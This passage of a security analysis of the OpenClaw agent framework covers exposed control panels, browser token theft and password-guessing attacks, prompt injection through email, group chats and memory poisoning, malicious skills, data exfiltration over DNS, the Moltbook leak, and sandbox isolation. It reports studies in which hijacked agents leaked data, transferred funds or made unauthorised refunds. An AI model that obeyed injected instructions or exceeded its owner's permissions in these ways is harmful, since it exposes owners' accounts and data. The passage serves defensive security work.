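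| 9 February (published) | 40,214 | Instances, on 28,663 addresses | Internet-wide scans | SecurityScorecard, in Infosecurity Magazine |
| Later in February | Over 135,000 | Instances | Live dashboard | SecurityScorecard, in The Register |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Instances, added up over four ports | Censys's label for the software | CyberDesserts, from Censys data |
| 7 April | 85,478 | Control panels | Internet-wide scans | Censys, in Help Net Security |
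| October (published) | Over 54,000 | Control panels | Internet-wide scans | Censys, in ClawBeat |

The growth in late January is well established because each company that measured it used the same method from day to day. Bitsight's daily scan found 177 per cent more instances on 28 January than on the 27th. Censys recorded a rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week.

Bitsight's total of over 30,000 is a different kind of number, because it includes every instance the company saw on any of thirteen days. If 10,000 panels were online at any time and new ones replaced 1,000 of them each day, the total after thirteen days would be 22,000. Cruz points out that owners were constantly starting and stopping their installations, so the number online on a typical day was probably well below 30,000. However, the scan covered only the default port, so it missed panels that used only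 another port.

Scanning speed also affects the count. Bitsight's ordinary scanner checks hundreds of ports on every address, so it takes a long time to cover the internet. On 27 January it recorded about 350 instances. Cruz explains that these were only the ones it happened to reach that day, so Bitsight built the faster single-port scan.

SecurityScorecard's figures are the hardest to interpret. According to Techzine, the company's first search, by title, found 24,034 instances, and the total had passed 40,000 by the time it finished the report. Techzine attributes the increase to growth during the investigation. If SecurityScorecard also added other fingerprints, part of the increase came from better searching. The total then more than tripled, and Penligent's *The headline is about infrastructure, not autonomy* cites a later report of more than 220,000. SecurityScorecard updates its dashboard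 every 15 minutes, so new findings appear quickly, but the total can only rise unless the company also removes machines that have gone offline.

CyberDesserts compares the earlier count of 135,000 with its own count of 63,070 and concludes that exposure fell by about 53 per cent in six weeks, as owners closed their ports and updated the software. It considers the two methods comparable because both companies identify OpenClaw by features of its replies. But the March search covered only four ports, and 63,005 of its 63,070 matches were on port 18789. It did not cover ports 80 and 443, where Hunt.io had found about half of the panels in February.

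Censys's own count a week later further weakens the case for a fall. It was 85,478, more than a third higher than the 63,070 from the earlier search of Censys's data. Exposure may have grown that much in seven days, but more likely the two searches covered different ports or recognised different versions. Either way, neither count is evidence of a fall from 135,000, because that figure came from another company's scans.

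The drop from 85,478 to just over 54,000 is better evidence of a decline, because Censys produced both figures and both are counts of control panels. It is still weak evidence, because it depends on a machine-written summary and the date of the second count is unclear. That count may be from the summer, since Censys's wider survey of exposed AI software ended in July. A real decline could also have several causes. A panel disappears from a search by address if its owner deletes the server. It also disappears if she moves it behind a tunnel, but the agent then still has access to all the same accounts.

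Some published figures are far higher than anything in the table. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats a report of more than 500,000 instances in late March, about eight times the number CyberDesserts found in the Censys data that month. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* describes a public list of 250,586 instances, and fanweixiao, in *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, gives 605,904 for what appears to be the same list. Each entry has a field for whether the instance is active, which suggests that the list keeps machines after they go offline. That would make it another running total. These figures have no published method, so they are not a good reason to reject the lower counts.

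The count from a daily scan can jump for no obvious reason, even when the method stays the same. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) reports daily scans for another group of agents, which people use to find and attack weak systems. The total rose from just under 3,700 to about 4,200 between 22 and 23 November, mostly because the count for one program tripled. A difference of this size between two scans of OpenClaw wouldn't be strong evidence that owners had changed anything.

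Most of the organisations behind these counts sell security products. Gen's press release advertises a new tool for checking skills, Hunt.io's post ends by offering a demonstration, and fanweixiao's page promotes a commercial service for running agents. They benefit when the problem looks large, so counts that others can check are preferable. Censys, Hunt.io and CyberDesserts published their queries, but Gen gave only a number.

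### How many exposed instances were open

All the totals in the table are counts of exposed instances, and Censys found that most of those it could reach still required a token. Some headlines don't distinguish exposure from open access. Gen's press release describes its 18,000 instances as "open for attack". HEAL Security's headline refers to 15,200 panels "with full system access", but that number comes from SecurityScorecard's estimate of how many instances had a flaw that an attacker could exploit to run commands on them (remote code execution). A known flaw is a good reason to update the software immediately, but it doesn't mean that the panel lets in anyone who opens the page.

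Nobody has published a reliable count of open instances across the internet. The writer who found 28,598 results on Shodan looked at 40 or 50 of them and reported that some were locked down and "a lot" were not. The sample is small, the writer did not clearly define "locked down", and the result is hard to reconcile with Censys's finding and with O'Reilly's, which was a few open panels among hundreds. A proper count would be difficult because a scanner can record whether a page requires a token, but confirming that a stranger can give the agent orders would require trying it on someone else's machine.

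A panel that requires a token may still be easy to break into. When Cruz tested the software, it accepted the single letter "a" as a token, which an attacker could guess almost at once. The panel can also check which device is connecting, but browsers block this check when the page is unencrypted and opened from another machine. The panel's error message included the name of a setting that turned the check off. Owners who used that setting had only the token to keep strangers out.

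Attackers are looking for these panels. Cruz quotes the operators of a honeypot on port 18789, who received the first probes within minutes. Some visitors tried prompt injection, but the more skilled ones ignored the model, connected directly to the gateway, and tried to bypass the login and run commands. According to CyberDesserts, the monitoring company GreyNoise saw 9,993 addresses probing port 18789 on 31 March and classified 3,282 as malicious. Other programs use the same port, so not all of this traffic was aimed at OpenClaw.

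It is less clear how many exposed instances attackers had taken over. SecurityScorecard linked 549 of them to earlier breaches, which Infosecurity Magazine presents as a sign that attackers were already getting in. But hosting companies reuse IP addresses, so an earlier breach may have happened on a previous customer's server. Even if the customer was the same, the attacker may not have come in through OpenClaw.

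## How an agent leaks data when its control panel is not public

Closing the port keeps strangers from connecting to the control panel directly, but data can still leak through the owner's browser, hostile text the agent reads, skills the owner installs, and outside services that hold the agent's keys. An internet scan detects none of these leaks, so an agent missing from every count of exposed agents in early 2026 could still have been leaking data.

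### The owner's browser

The owner's web browser can still connect to a program that listens only on loopback, because the browser runs on the same machine. It also runs code from every site she visits. The browser's same-origin policy normally stops one site's code from reading another server's replies, but it doesn't cover WebSockets, the long-lived connections that OpenClaw's control panel uses to exchange messages with the gateway. The browser only reports which site opened a WebSocket, so the receiving program has to refuse connections from unapproved sites.

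In January 2026, OpenClaw's gateway accepted connections from any website. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes an attack that combines this weakness with a flaw in the control panel. The panel could take the gateway's address from the link that opened it, save that address, and immediately connect to it and send the owner's stored token. If the owner clicked a link containing the address of an attacker's server, or visited a page that opened one, the panel sent the token to that server.

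An attacker who has the token still can't connect directly to a gateway on loopback. depthfirst got around this by connecting from the hostile page, inside the owner's browser. The gateway received a valid token from 127.0.0.1 and gave the page full control. Sandboxing didn't help, regardless of the flaws in OpenClaw's own sandbox, because the token also gives access to the security settings. The page could turn off approval prompts and make commands run on the host instead of in the container. The attack didn't require the owner to type or approve anything.

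*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* describes a different flaw under the same number: the gateway had an address that exported stored credentials to anyone who requested them, without a login. That flaw would have endangered only panels that strangers could reach, and closing the port would have fixed it.

The project's advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) reproduces, settles the disagreement. It describes the malicious link and the stolen token, and confirms that the attack works on gateways that listen only on loopback. The official CVE record, as published by GCVE (2026), links to this advisory and to depthfirst's post. The fix is also consistent with the advisory's account, because the panel now asks the owner to confirm a new gateway address, which would do nothing about an unprotected export page. Version 2026.1.29 is the first with the fix. Any earlier installation was vulnerable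 if its owner had logged in to the panel. Updating doesn't cancel a stolen token, so depthfirst advises owners who suspect a leak to replace theirs.

By late February the gateway was checking which site had opened a connection, but not in every case. *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026) describes an attack that Luz's employer, Oasis Security, named ClawJacked. The attack doesn't need a stolen token because a hostile web page guesses the gateway's password.

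The gateway checked the site only when the connecting program identified itself as the control panel or the web chat, so a page could skip the check by claiming to be the command-line program. Other machines got ten password attempts a minute and then a five-minute lockout, but the gateway didn't count failed attempts from loopback. In Oasis's lab, a page made more than 300 guesses a second, enough to try 10,000 common passwords in about half a minute. After a correct guess, the gateway registered the page as a new device without asking the owner, because it approved local devices automatically.

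The page could then read old conversations, rewrite the agent's memory, send messages through the owner's channels and add scheduled jobs. The gateway removed secret values from its configuration before sending it, so the page couldn't download the keys directly. But if the agent had disk access, the page could instruct it to read the keys from their files. Both this attack and the reverse-proxy exposures were possible because the software treated a network address as proof of who was connecting.

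GitLab's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) calls ClawJacked "serious, but conditional", because the owner has to open a hostile page, which then has to guess the password. That seems fair, since 300 guesses a second would quickly find a short human-chosen password but could not realistically find a long random token. OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) accordingly rates ClawJacked's severity at 7.5 out of 10, against 8.8 for the stolen-token flaw.

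Luz and the copy of the advisory in Miggo's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* give 2026.2.25 as the repaired version. Paganini (2026), in *ClawJacked flaw exposed OpenClaw users to data theft*, gives 2026.2.26, so the earlier number is better supported. The update checks which site each direct browser connection comes from, limits password guesses over these connections even on loopback, and no longer pairs unknown browser programs silently.

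Whether the attack worked also depended on the browser. In February 2026, Safari blocked such connections from encrypted pages, while Chrome and Edge allowed them without a prompt. Firefox had begun to show a permission prompt, but mostly to people who had chosen its strict privacy mode.

Closing the port would not have fixed several other flaws, all of them narrow. Until version 2026.2.1, websites could also connect over loopback to the relay for OpenClaw's optional browser extension without a token, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-28458* (2026). In other cases, the software sent credentials to the wrong place with no hostile page involved. OSV's *GHSA-9f4w-67g7-mqwv* (2026) describes a setup process that kept an address after the owner declined to trust it, then sent the gateway's credentials there. The optional Microsoft Teams extension could attach an access token when it retried a download,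 according to OSV's *GHSA-7vwx-582j-j332* (2026). Corgea's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* describes a flaw that let the model choose the address that received the gateway's credentials, though only an address on the same machine.

### Hostile text in mail, web pages and feeds

Updates fixed the browser flaws, but none has ended prompt injection. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, point out that tool results reach the model in the same stream of text as its instructions, so hostile text can arrive halfway through a long job that began with a harmless request.

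For untrusted text to cause a leak, an agent must be able to read that text, access private data, and send data out. Security Boulevard's *Latest OpenClaw Flaw Can Let Malicious Websites Hijack Local AI Agents* (2026) reports that OpenClaw meets all three conditions. Suppose an owner asks her agent to deal with the morning's email. One message looks like a forwarded discussion in which several people have already approved sending a summary of the inbox to an outside address. The agent assumes its owner knows about the arrangement, and it uses permissions she gave it to read her recent messages and email the summary.

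Removing any one of these conditions prevents the leak. If the mailbox contains nothing private, neither does the summary, and if the agent can't send anything out, the summary stays on the machine.

Data leaks are hard to block because an agent can send data out in many ways besides email. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 12 of 15 attempts to get data out of QClaw, an OpenClaw variant, succeeded. Some used DNS, the system that turns names such as example.com into network addresses. Looking up a name sends it to servers elsewhere, so an agent that can't open a web page can still leak data by encoding it in the name. Fifteen attempts on one variant give only a rough success rate, but they show that turning off outgoing email isn't enough.

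In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) measured how often injection works from start to finish. They installed OpenClaw on a rented virtual server and connected it to working test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and to a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They ran 169 attacks on each of five models. An attack counted as successful only if the hostile text influenced the agent and the attacker's goal was achieved. A language model judged the results, and the researchers also checked evidence such as sent emails and transaction records.

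| Where the hostile text was | Attacks per model | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| Link to a code repository or package | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| Document on the agent's machine | 50 | 0% | 50% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 20% |
| Public web page | 50 | 0% | 20% |
| All attacks | 169 | 10.7% | 29.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest total and Gemini 3.1 Pro the highest. The totals depend heavily on the mix of attacks. Of Opus 4.6's 18 failures, 15 were in group chats, two involved repositories and one involved an email. Without the group chats, its failure rate would have been about 2 per cent.

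The group-chat failures came at least partly from OpenClaw rather than the models. Zhao and colleagues inspected the software and found that it labelled messages from other group members as coming from the user, whereas it labelled emails and web pages as tool results. The attacker's account had never paired with the agent and couldn't message it privately, but pairing codes gave no protection once both were in the same group.

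These figures don't measure the chance that a given hostile email will succeed, since an attacker can send just the one email in fifty that worked on Opus 4.6. They also include attacks that don't leak data. Two of the five goals were to send out private data, and the others were to turn off the firewall, run the attacker's code and transfer cryptocurrency. The study also lacks repeated runs and confidence intervals, and the repository result is based on four cases.

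Zhao and colleagues then added a filter for incoming text and a set of rules that checked each tool call before it ran. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the model, none of the attacks succeeded, and the rules interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls during ordinary work. But the researchers had written some of the rules for these particular attacks, so the result is weak evidence that the defenses would stop attacks nobody has anticipated.

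Injected text can also cause harm later if the agent saves it. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini connected to Gmail and to Stripe, a payment service. They planted false information in one session and made a related request in another. Without tampering, the agent carried out harmful actions in 10.0 to 36.7 per cent of cases, depending on the model. With false entries in its memory, the rate rose to an average of 74.4 per cent across the models. For example, a false note about the owner's business habits could make an unauthorised refund look routine.

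The models accepted between 87.5 and 100 per cent of the false memories. But the prompts reached the agent over Telegram, so the test doesn't measure how often text hidden in an email or web page would get into memory. It is better evidence for what happens once the text is there.

Wang and colleagues also tried telling the agent to wait for the owner's approval before changing its memory and identity files. The average success rate of planting attempts fell from 87 to 5 per cent, but the agent stopped making at least 86 per cent of legitimate changes. An owner who wants an assistant that learns her preferences would probably turn this protection off.

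### Malicious skills

Instead of hiding instructions in an email, an attacker can put them in a skill that the owner installs herself. Owners often find skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. Microsoft describes how a poisoned skill could lead to lasting control in five steps: distribution, installation, access to the agent's stored state, use of its credentials, and persistence. The scenario is a plausible attack that Microsoft reconstructed, not a record of a single incident.

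Suppose the owner wants a skill that turns photographed receipts into a spreadsheet. An attacker publishes one on ClawHub and recommends it in online forums. Either the owner installs it or, in a permissive setup, the agent installs it without her approval while looking for a way to finish a job.

The skill can now read the gateway's tokens, settings and transcripts, and it can change the files that contain the agent's standing instructions and scheduled tasks. The attacker uses a copied mail token to read her mail through the provider's normal interface, so the activity in the provider's logs looks like the agent doing its job. The attacker keeps control by adding a scheduled task or granting an outside app access to her account. Deleting the skill doesn't undo these changes, and a virus scanner may find nothing because no malicious program has to remain.

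Microsoft recommends approving each installation as if it were third-party code, pinning approved skills to a known version, and rebuilding the machine at any sign of odd behaviour. For the rebuild, it distinguishes a backup of `.openclaw/workspace/`, which contains the agent's working files without credentials, from a backup of the whole `.openclaw/` folder, which also includes tokens that the attacker may already have. The workspace backup can still contain planted instructions, so the owner has to read the files before restoring them.

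The model is a poor safeguard against a skill's code. It reads a skill's written instructions and may refuse them, but scripts can run on the host without the model examining them. In tests by Wang and colleagues, attacks through skills succeeded 55.4 to 88.5 per cent of the time. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most vulnerable model, a security skill with a checklist to complete before each action. The success rate of attacks through false memories fell from 89.2 to 17.5 per cent, but the rate for malicious skills fell only from 88.5 to 63.8 per cent.

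How common such skills are on ClawHub is uncertain, because the published counts differ by a factor of more than twenty:

- *ClawdPwned* examined 2,556 skills and classified 49, or 1.9 per cent, as likely malicious. It gives OpenClaw's GitHub stars as over 141,000, which suggests a date in February 2026.
- Tenable reports that an OpenClaw bot at Koi, another security company, had identified a few hundred.
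- Luz, writing on 26 February, puts the number at over 1,000 but doesn't name the audit or the number of skills examined.

The definitions also differ, but that does not explain the gap. *ClawdPwned* judged skills against a list of the ten main risks in language-model applications, published by the security organisation OWASP. Its examples include skills that collect wallet keys or LinkedIn passwords, which would harm the person who installs them, and one that manipulates Reddit votes with several accounts, which mainly harms other people. Luz describes fake add-ons that installed password-stealing programs and back doors. That definition is narrower, so it should have produced a lower count from the same skills. Luz's higher count more likely came from a larger or later sample, or included skills that ClawHub had already removed.

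*ClawdPwned* reports that 92.4 per cent of the 49 malicious skills disclose sensitive information, but no whole number out of 49 gives that percentage. The figure must describe some other group, perhaps a larger set of suspicious skills.

*ClawdPwned* is the best basis for a rate because it states its sample and criteria. But 1.9 per cent isn't an owner's chance of installing a malicious skill, which depends on which skills people download, and attackers promote theirs. One popular malicious skill can do more harm than dozens that nobody installs.

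### Keys held by outside services: the Moltbook leak

An agent also leaves credentials with the services it joins. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gave each registered agent a key for its account there. Researchers at the security company Wiz found the site's whole database open to the public on 31 January 2026, as they describe in *Hacking Moltbook*. O'Reilly, who had documented the exposed control panels a few days earlier, found the same fault independently.

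Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. Sites built on Supabase normally include a public key in the code that visitors' browsers download. The key is harmless if the site's developer has set rules for which rows of the database each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone who copied the key could read and write everything in the database. Moltbook's founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

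The database contained keys to 1.5 million agents' Moltbook accounts, which Fortune (2026) describes as API keys for the agents. A thief could use them to post and send messages as any agent on the site, but not to access Claude or ChatGPT accounts, log in to an agent's gateway, or run commands on its owner's machine. About 17,000 owners had registered all 1.5 million agents.

The fault at Moltbook also exposed private messages, which were more dangerous for some owners. Wiz found 4,060 conversations stored without encryption. Some contained working credentials for services unconnected to Moltbook, including OpenAI keys that agents had sent each other. Anyone who copied such a key could have used the OpenAI account at its owner's expense.

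Write access may have been worse still. Wiz changed a live post to prove that it could, and an attacker could have hidden instructions in posts that thousands of agents were reading. Microsoft warns that when agents check any shared feed on a schedule, a single malicious post can reach many of them at once. It is not known whether anyone planted such instructions before Wiz reported the fault.

Moltbook closed the gaps in just over three hours. Its first repair protected the agent keys, but anyone could still change public posts for more than an hour afterward. Owners could do nothing about the gaps from their own computers. An agent in a perfectly configured virtual machine, with no open ports and no malicious skills, had its Moltbook key exposed like all the others. Owners could, however, have limited their agents' credentials so that the agents had no valuable keys to paste into messages.

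### What a separate machine changes

The agent in *LivePI* ran on its own virtual server, but hostile emails still got it to misuse its accounts. How much a separate machine helps against browser attacks depends on how the owner opens the control panel. If the gateway listens on another machine's loopback address, a hostile page on the owner's laptop can't reach it at 127.0.0.1. But an SSH tunnel makes the remote gateway available at the laptop's own loopback address, and the connection appears to come from the gateway's own machine. While the tunnel is open, the page can reach the gateway much as if the gateway were on the laptop. The agent may also load hostile pages in a browser on its own machine, where the gateway is local.

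The table covers the case where the agent uses its owner's real accounts and the separate machine has no shared folders or paired devices that connect it to her computer.

| Route | Effect of a separate machine | What the attacker can still get |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile website in the owner's everyday browser, which has no connection to the panel | Stops it | Nothing from the agent |
| Hostile website while that browser is connected to the panel | Limits it | The agent's machine and all its accounts, if the gateway has an unpatched flaw |
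| Prompt injection aimed at files | Limits it | Files on the agent's machine |
| Prompt injection aimed at mail or other online accounts | Leaves it untouched | Everything the agent's logins allow |
| Malicious skill | Limits it | The agent's files, memory and stored tokens |
| Leak at an outside service | Leaves it untouched | Keys and messages held by that service |

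## Choosing the machine and limiting its network

A separate machine limits several of these leaks, but "separate" can mean anything from a second login on the same laptop to a rented server in another country. These setups share different things with the owner's computer, and an attacker who controls the agent might be able to use anything shared to reach that computer.

### Five places to run an agent

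The table assumes that the agent has no administrator rights. Wherever it runs, it can still use every account the owner has given it.

| Place | What it shares with the owner's computer | What would cross the boundary | Cost | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Kernel, hardware, loopback and network | A flaw in the kernel, or files with loose permissions | Nothing | Programs that listen on loopback, and the home network |
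| Container | Kernel, plus any folders and network the owner allows | A flaw in the kernel, or a permissive setting | Nothing, apart from the time to set it up | Mounted folders, and whatever the network setting allows |
| Virtual machine | Hardware, plus any shared folders | A flaw in the hypervisor, or a shared folder | Several gigabytes of memory and disk | Usually the home network |
| Dedicated computer | The home network | An attack on another device over that network | The price of a computer, and electricity | Other devices in the home |
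| Rented cloud instance | Nothing, unless the owner connects them | A private network or synchronised folder that links the two | From a few dollars a month | A public address, and the provider's credential service |

A separate user account is the weakest of the five. The operating system keeps the agent's commands out of the owner's private files, but both accounts use the same loopback address. A program under the agent's account can therefore connect to a database the owner runs on 127.0.0.1, and the owner's programs can connect to the agent's gateway. OpenClaw still accepts an operating-system account as a boundary. Its guidance calls for one gateway for each group of people who trust each other, preferably with its own user account, computer or server.

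A container on a Linux computer uses the host's kernel directly. On a Mac or a Windows computer, Docker's desktop program runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so a program that exploits the Linux kernel reaches that virtual machine first. This helps less than it might, because the virtual machine can normally read folders from the owner's system so that containers can mount them. (Mounting makes a folder on the host appear inside the container. The files in it are the real ones, not copies.)

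When a virtual machine fails to isolate an agent, the cause is usually a setting the owner chose. Hypervisor flaws that let a program escape are rare, but a shared folder gives the agent access to files on the host computer, and a shared clipboard may give it a password the owner has just copied. A virtual machine also makes recovery easy, because the owner can save a snapshot before connecting anything and restore it later.

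Dedicated computers for agents became fashionable along with OpenClaw. Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* describes enthusiasts who bought a Mac mini, Apple's small desktop computer, just to run OpenClaw, mainly because it suits a program that should always be on. A new computer contains nothing private, but a retired laptop may still hold old documents and saved logins, so the owner should erase it before installing the agent.

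A rented cloud server is the furthest from the owner's files, but its isolation also depends on the security of the owner's account with the hosting company. Anyone who gets into that account can usually reset the server's password, copy its disk or change its firewall.

Some cloud services offer sandboxes that run only when there is work to do. In January 2026, Cloudflare published an example called Moltworker, after OpenClaw's name at the time, and described it as a proof of concept, not a supported product. Moltworker runs the gateway in a Cloudflare container, which has its own virtual machine, and puts Cloudflare's login service in front of the control panel. The owner needs a paid plan, which starts at about five dollars a month, and pays extra for running time.

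When such a container stops, it loses its disk, including any program an intruder has left there. The agent's memory and settings would be lost too, so the owner can have Moltworker copy them to Cloudflare's storage service and restore them at the next start. This also restores any instruction that an attacker planted in the memory.

### Why a container protects only as well as its settings

Whoever starts a container can leave out any of the restrictions that isolate it from the host. OpenClaw's sandbox is a good example because researchers have compared its code before and after the project fixed it.

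When an owner turns the sandbox on, the agent's commands and file operations run in a container. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the gateway stays on the host, so a process in the container can't directly access the stored credentials. By default, the Docker version's container has no network, and its tools get their own working folder instead of the agent's usual one. But in the sandbox's `non-main` mode, the owner's main conversation with the agent stays on the host. Any tool the owner marks as elevated also runs outside the container.

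These strict defaults can be inconvenient, which tempts owners to relax them. For example, OpenClaw's basic container image doesn't include Node, a program that many skills need. An owner can build a new image that includes Node or have OpenClaw install it when the container starts, but installing it at startup requires giving the container network access, a writable system disk and root privileges.

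*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) studied 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Of these, 39 concern the container boundary, including two critical and 14 high-severity ones. OpenClaw's early code inserted sandbox settings from its configuration into the command that starts the container without checking them. This was safe only if a trusted owner had written the settings, but a malicious plugin, or an agent with access to the configuration, could also have written them.

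Several settings could undo the isolation. One could mount the Docker socket, the file through which programs control Docker. A process with access to the socket can start another container with the host's disk mounted. Another setting could put the container on the host's network, and others could switch off the kernel's extra limits on what a container's processes may do. The project's test data included a Docker socket mount, which the old code would have accepted.

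The repair added 691 lines of code and removed six. Of the new lines, 208 form a module that checks the settings before Docker receives them. It rejects mounts of system folders such as `/etc`, the Docker socket, and any folder that contains them. It works out where a path really leads before comparing it with the list of blocked paths. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude from the size of the change that the earlier isolation came entirely from Docker's defaults and that nothing in OpenClaw enforced it.

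Current versions also block common credential folders, such as `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`, but no blocklist can cover everything an owner considers private. They may mount a folder of contracts for one job and forget that the agent can still read it.

Adding a second container can weaken the boundary. If the owner runs the gateway in a container and also turns on the Docker sandbox, the gateway needs the host's Docker socket to start the sandbox containers. OpenClaw warns against mounting the socket in the sandbox, but here the gateway has it, so an intruder who takes over the gateway could control the host through Docker. Running the gateway in a virtual machine avoids this problem because the gateway uses the socket of the Docker inside that virtual machine.

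CVE-2026-24763 is a flaw in how OpenClaw ran commands in the sandbox rather than in what the owner had mounted. According to MITRE's *Authenticated Command Injection in OpenClaw Docker Execution via PATH Environment Variable* (2026), OpenClaw unsafely handled PATH, the variable that lists the folders where a shell looks for programs, when it built a shell command for the container. A logged-in user who controlled PATH could therefore influence what ran in the container. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-24763* (2026) mentions new tests to stop it from returning.

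The flaw has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, but the official record describes effects only within the container, not an escape to the host. An attacker who exploited the flaw would have reached the mounted folders and any network the container had, so the damage again depended on the owner's settings. An assessment from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, added to the record on 4 February, lists no known exploitation.

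### The case for containers

Running commands in a container is still safer than running them on the host. An attacker needs a flaw or a careless setting to get out of a container, but needs neither if the commands already run on the host. Even the early sandbox, with its unchecked settings, would have confined an agent unless the owner had loosened those settings or someone else had managed to change them first.

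Containers also protect well against accidents. If an agent tries to delete its temporary files but runs the command in the wrong folder on the host, it could delete the owner's photos. In a container with no mounted folders, the same mistake deletes a working copy, and the owner can replace the container in seconds. OpenClaw claims that the sandbox "materially limits filesystem and process access when the model does something dumb", though it doesn't call it a perfect security boundary. That seems fair, since a mistaken command doesn't usually exploit a kernel flaw to escape the container.

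A container costs nothing and runs on a computer the owner already has. Many people who wouldn't buy a second computer or learn to maintain a server might still use a container. For them, the realistic alternative is an agent with no isolation. Containers also work well inside the other places listed in the table. On a dedicated computer, for example, a container can keep the agent's commands from reaching the gateway's credentials on the same disk.

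### The Claw Chain flaws

In April 2026, the data-security company Cyera reported four more flaws to OpenClaw. It published a summary on 15 May as *Claw Chain* (2026). Two of the flaws affected OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in isolation, which OpenClaw can use as its sandbox instead of Docker.

With OpenShell, the agent's commands run in a managed environment that may be on another machine, and OpenClaw passes files to and from that environment. Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* (2026) traces both file flaws to a timing gap in these transfers. OpenClaw checked that a path was inside the permitted folder, then read or wrote the file in a separate step. Between the two steps, a program could replace the path with a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. OpenClaw would then read or write a file outside the permitted folder.

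The repairs remove the gap. When OpenClaw reads a file, it now opens the file first and then checks the one it opened, according to OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026). When it writes a file, it now works out the real destination, rejects unsafe symbolic links, and uses functions that can write only within the permitted folder, according to OSV's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026).

The other two flaws didn't depend on OpenShell. One was in a local connection between the gateway and the programs it starts. A program on this connection needed a valid token, but it also reported whether it was acting for the owner, and OpenClaw didn't check this. A program with limited rights could therefore gain the owner's rights and change the gateway's configuration or schedule jobs. OpenClaw now uses tokens issued by the server to determine whether a program is acting for the owner.

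The last flaw affected owners who let the agent run only approved commands. OpenClaw checked the text of a command, but the shell could later replace a variable's name in that text with its value, so an apparently harmless command could print an API key. The fix makes the check stricter. Suwansathit and colleagues found several flaws in this feature that arise because a check on a command's text has to predict everything the shell will do with it.

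The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* states that version 2026.4.22 fixed all four. Cyera reported the flaws on 22 April, and the project had the fixes in its code the next day.

Published severity scores for the writing flaw differ widely. Cyera gives 9.6 out of 10, OSV gives 5.3 or 6.0 depending on the version of the scoring system, and The Hacker News' *Four OpenClaw Flaws Enable Data Theft, Privilege Escalation, and Persistence* (2026) lists both 9.6 and 6.3. The lower scores reflect that the attacker must already have some access and get the timing right. But they cover only damage to files, and an intruder who can write to the right file on the host can often get the host to run a program later. A score of 5.3 is therefore probably too low for an owner who relies on the sandbox to contain a hijacked agent, though 9.6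 is too high for everyone else.

Cyera also cites about 65,000 exposed instances in Shodan and 180,000 in ZoomEye, another search engine, as evidence of a current danger. Those numbers don't measure how many owners the flaws affected, because an attacker could start from hostile text or a malicious plugin without reaching the control panel, and the two file flaws mattered only to owners who had chosen OpenShell.

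OpenClaw had already repaired similar mistakes twice that spring. GitLab's *GHSA-mj4p-rc52-m843* (2026), from March, describes a sandbox that checked a file's destination but could create the temporary copy somewhere else. GitLab's *GHSA-cwf8-44x6-32c2* (2026), from April, describes an escape through OpenShell's file synchronisation, again with symbolic links. All of these flaws were in code that moves files across the sandbox boundary. Even a remote sandbox gives little protection if software on the local machine can follow a misleading path and overwrite a local file. It is safer to exchange fewer files and to copy them by hand where practical.

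### Isolation tools available in 2026

Several tools now automate more of this setup. One is Docker Sandboxes (Docker, 2026), which runs an agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly. This gives the agent its own kernel, though the setup is much like a container's. The agent's connections go through a proxy that can refuse destinations the owner hasn't approved.

The proxy also adds the key for the model provider to each request after the request leaves the sandbox. The agent never has the key, so it can't reveal it. An attacker who controls the agent can still send requests through the proxy and run up the owner's bill, but only while the agent is running.

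NVIDIA offers NemoClaw, a more restrictive way to run OpenClaw in OpenShell. According to NVIDIA's *What's the difference between running OpenClaw with the stock OpenShell community sandbox*, updated in June, NemoClaw makes OpenClaw's configuration folder unchangeable and allows writing only to a few named places. It also filters sensitive variables from the host and removes programs that an intruder could use to build software or probe the network. The unchangeable configuration addresses the mistake in OpenClaw's early sandbox, because an agent that can't edit its settings can't loosen its own restrictions. These claims come from NVIDIA's description of its own product, which doesn't include an independent test.

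OpenClaw can also run an agent's tools on any computer that accepts SSH logins. It copies the working folder to that computer once and doesn't automatically copy changes back, so less data passes from the agent's side to the gateway's. The gateway and its credentials stay where they were, and the owner has to set the other computer's network rules herself.

Some of OpenClaw's rivals isolate commands by design. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists more than two dozen similar projects, including NanoClaw, which runs in containers, and Autobot, which uses the kernel's own restrictions. The list describes how each project is positioned but doesn't rank them by security.

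### Reaching the agent without opening it to the internet

Wherever the agent runs, its owner needs a way to load the control panel. The safest arrangement is to leave the gateway on loopback and connect to it through something that has its own login. OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* recommends the narrowest arrangement that does the job, beginning with an SSH tunnel:

`ssh -N -L 18789:127.0.0.1:18789 owner@agent-machine`

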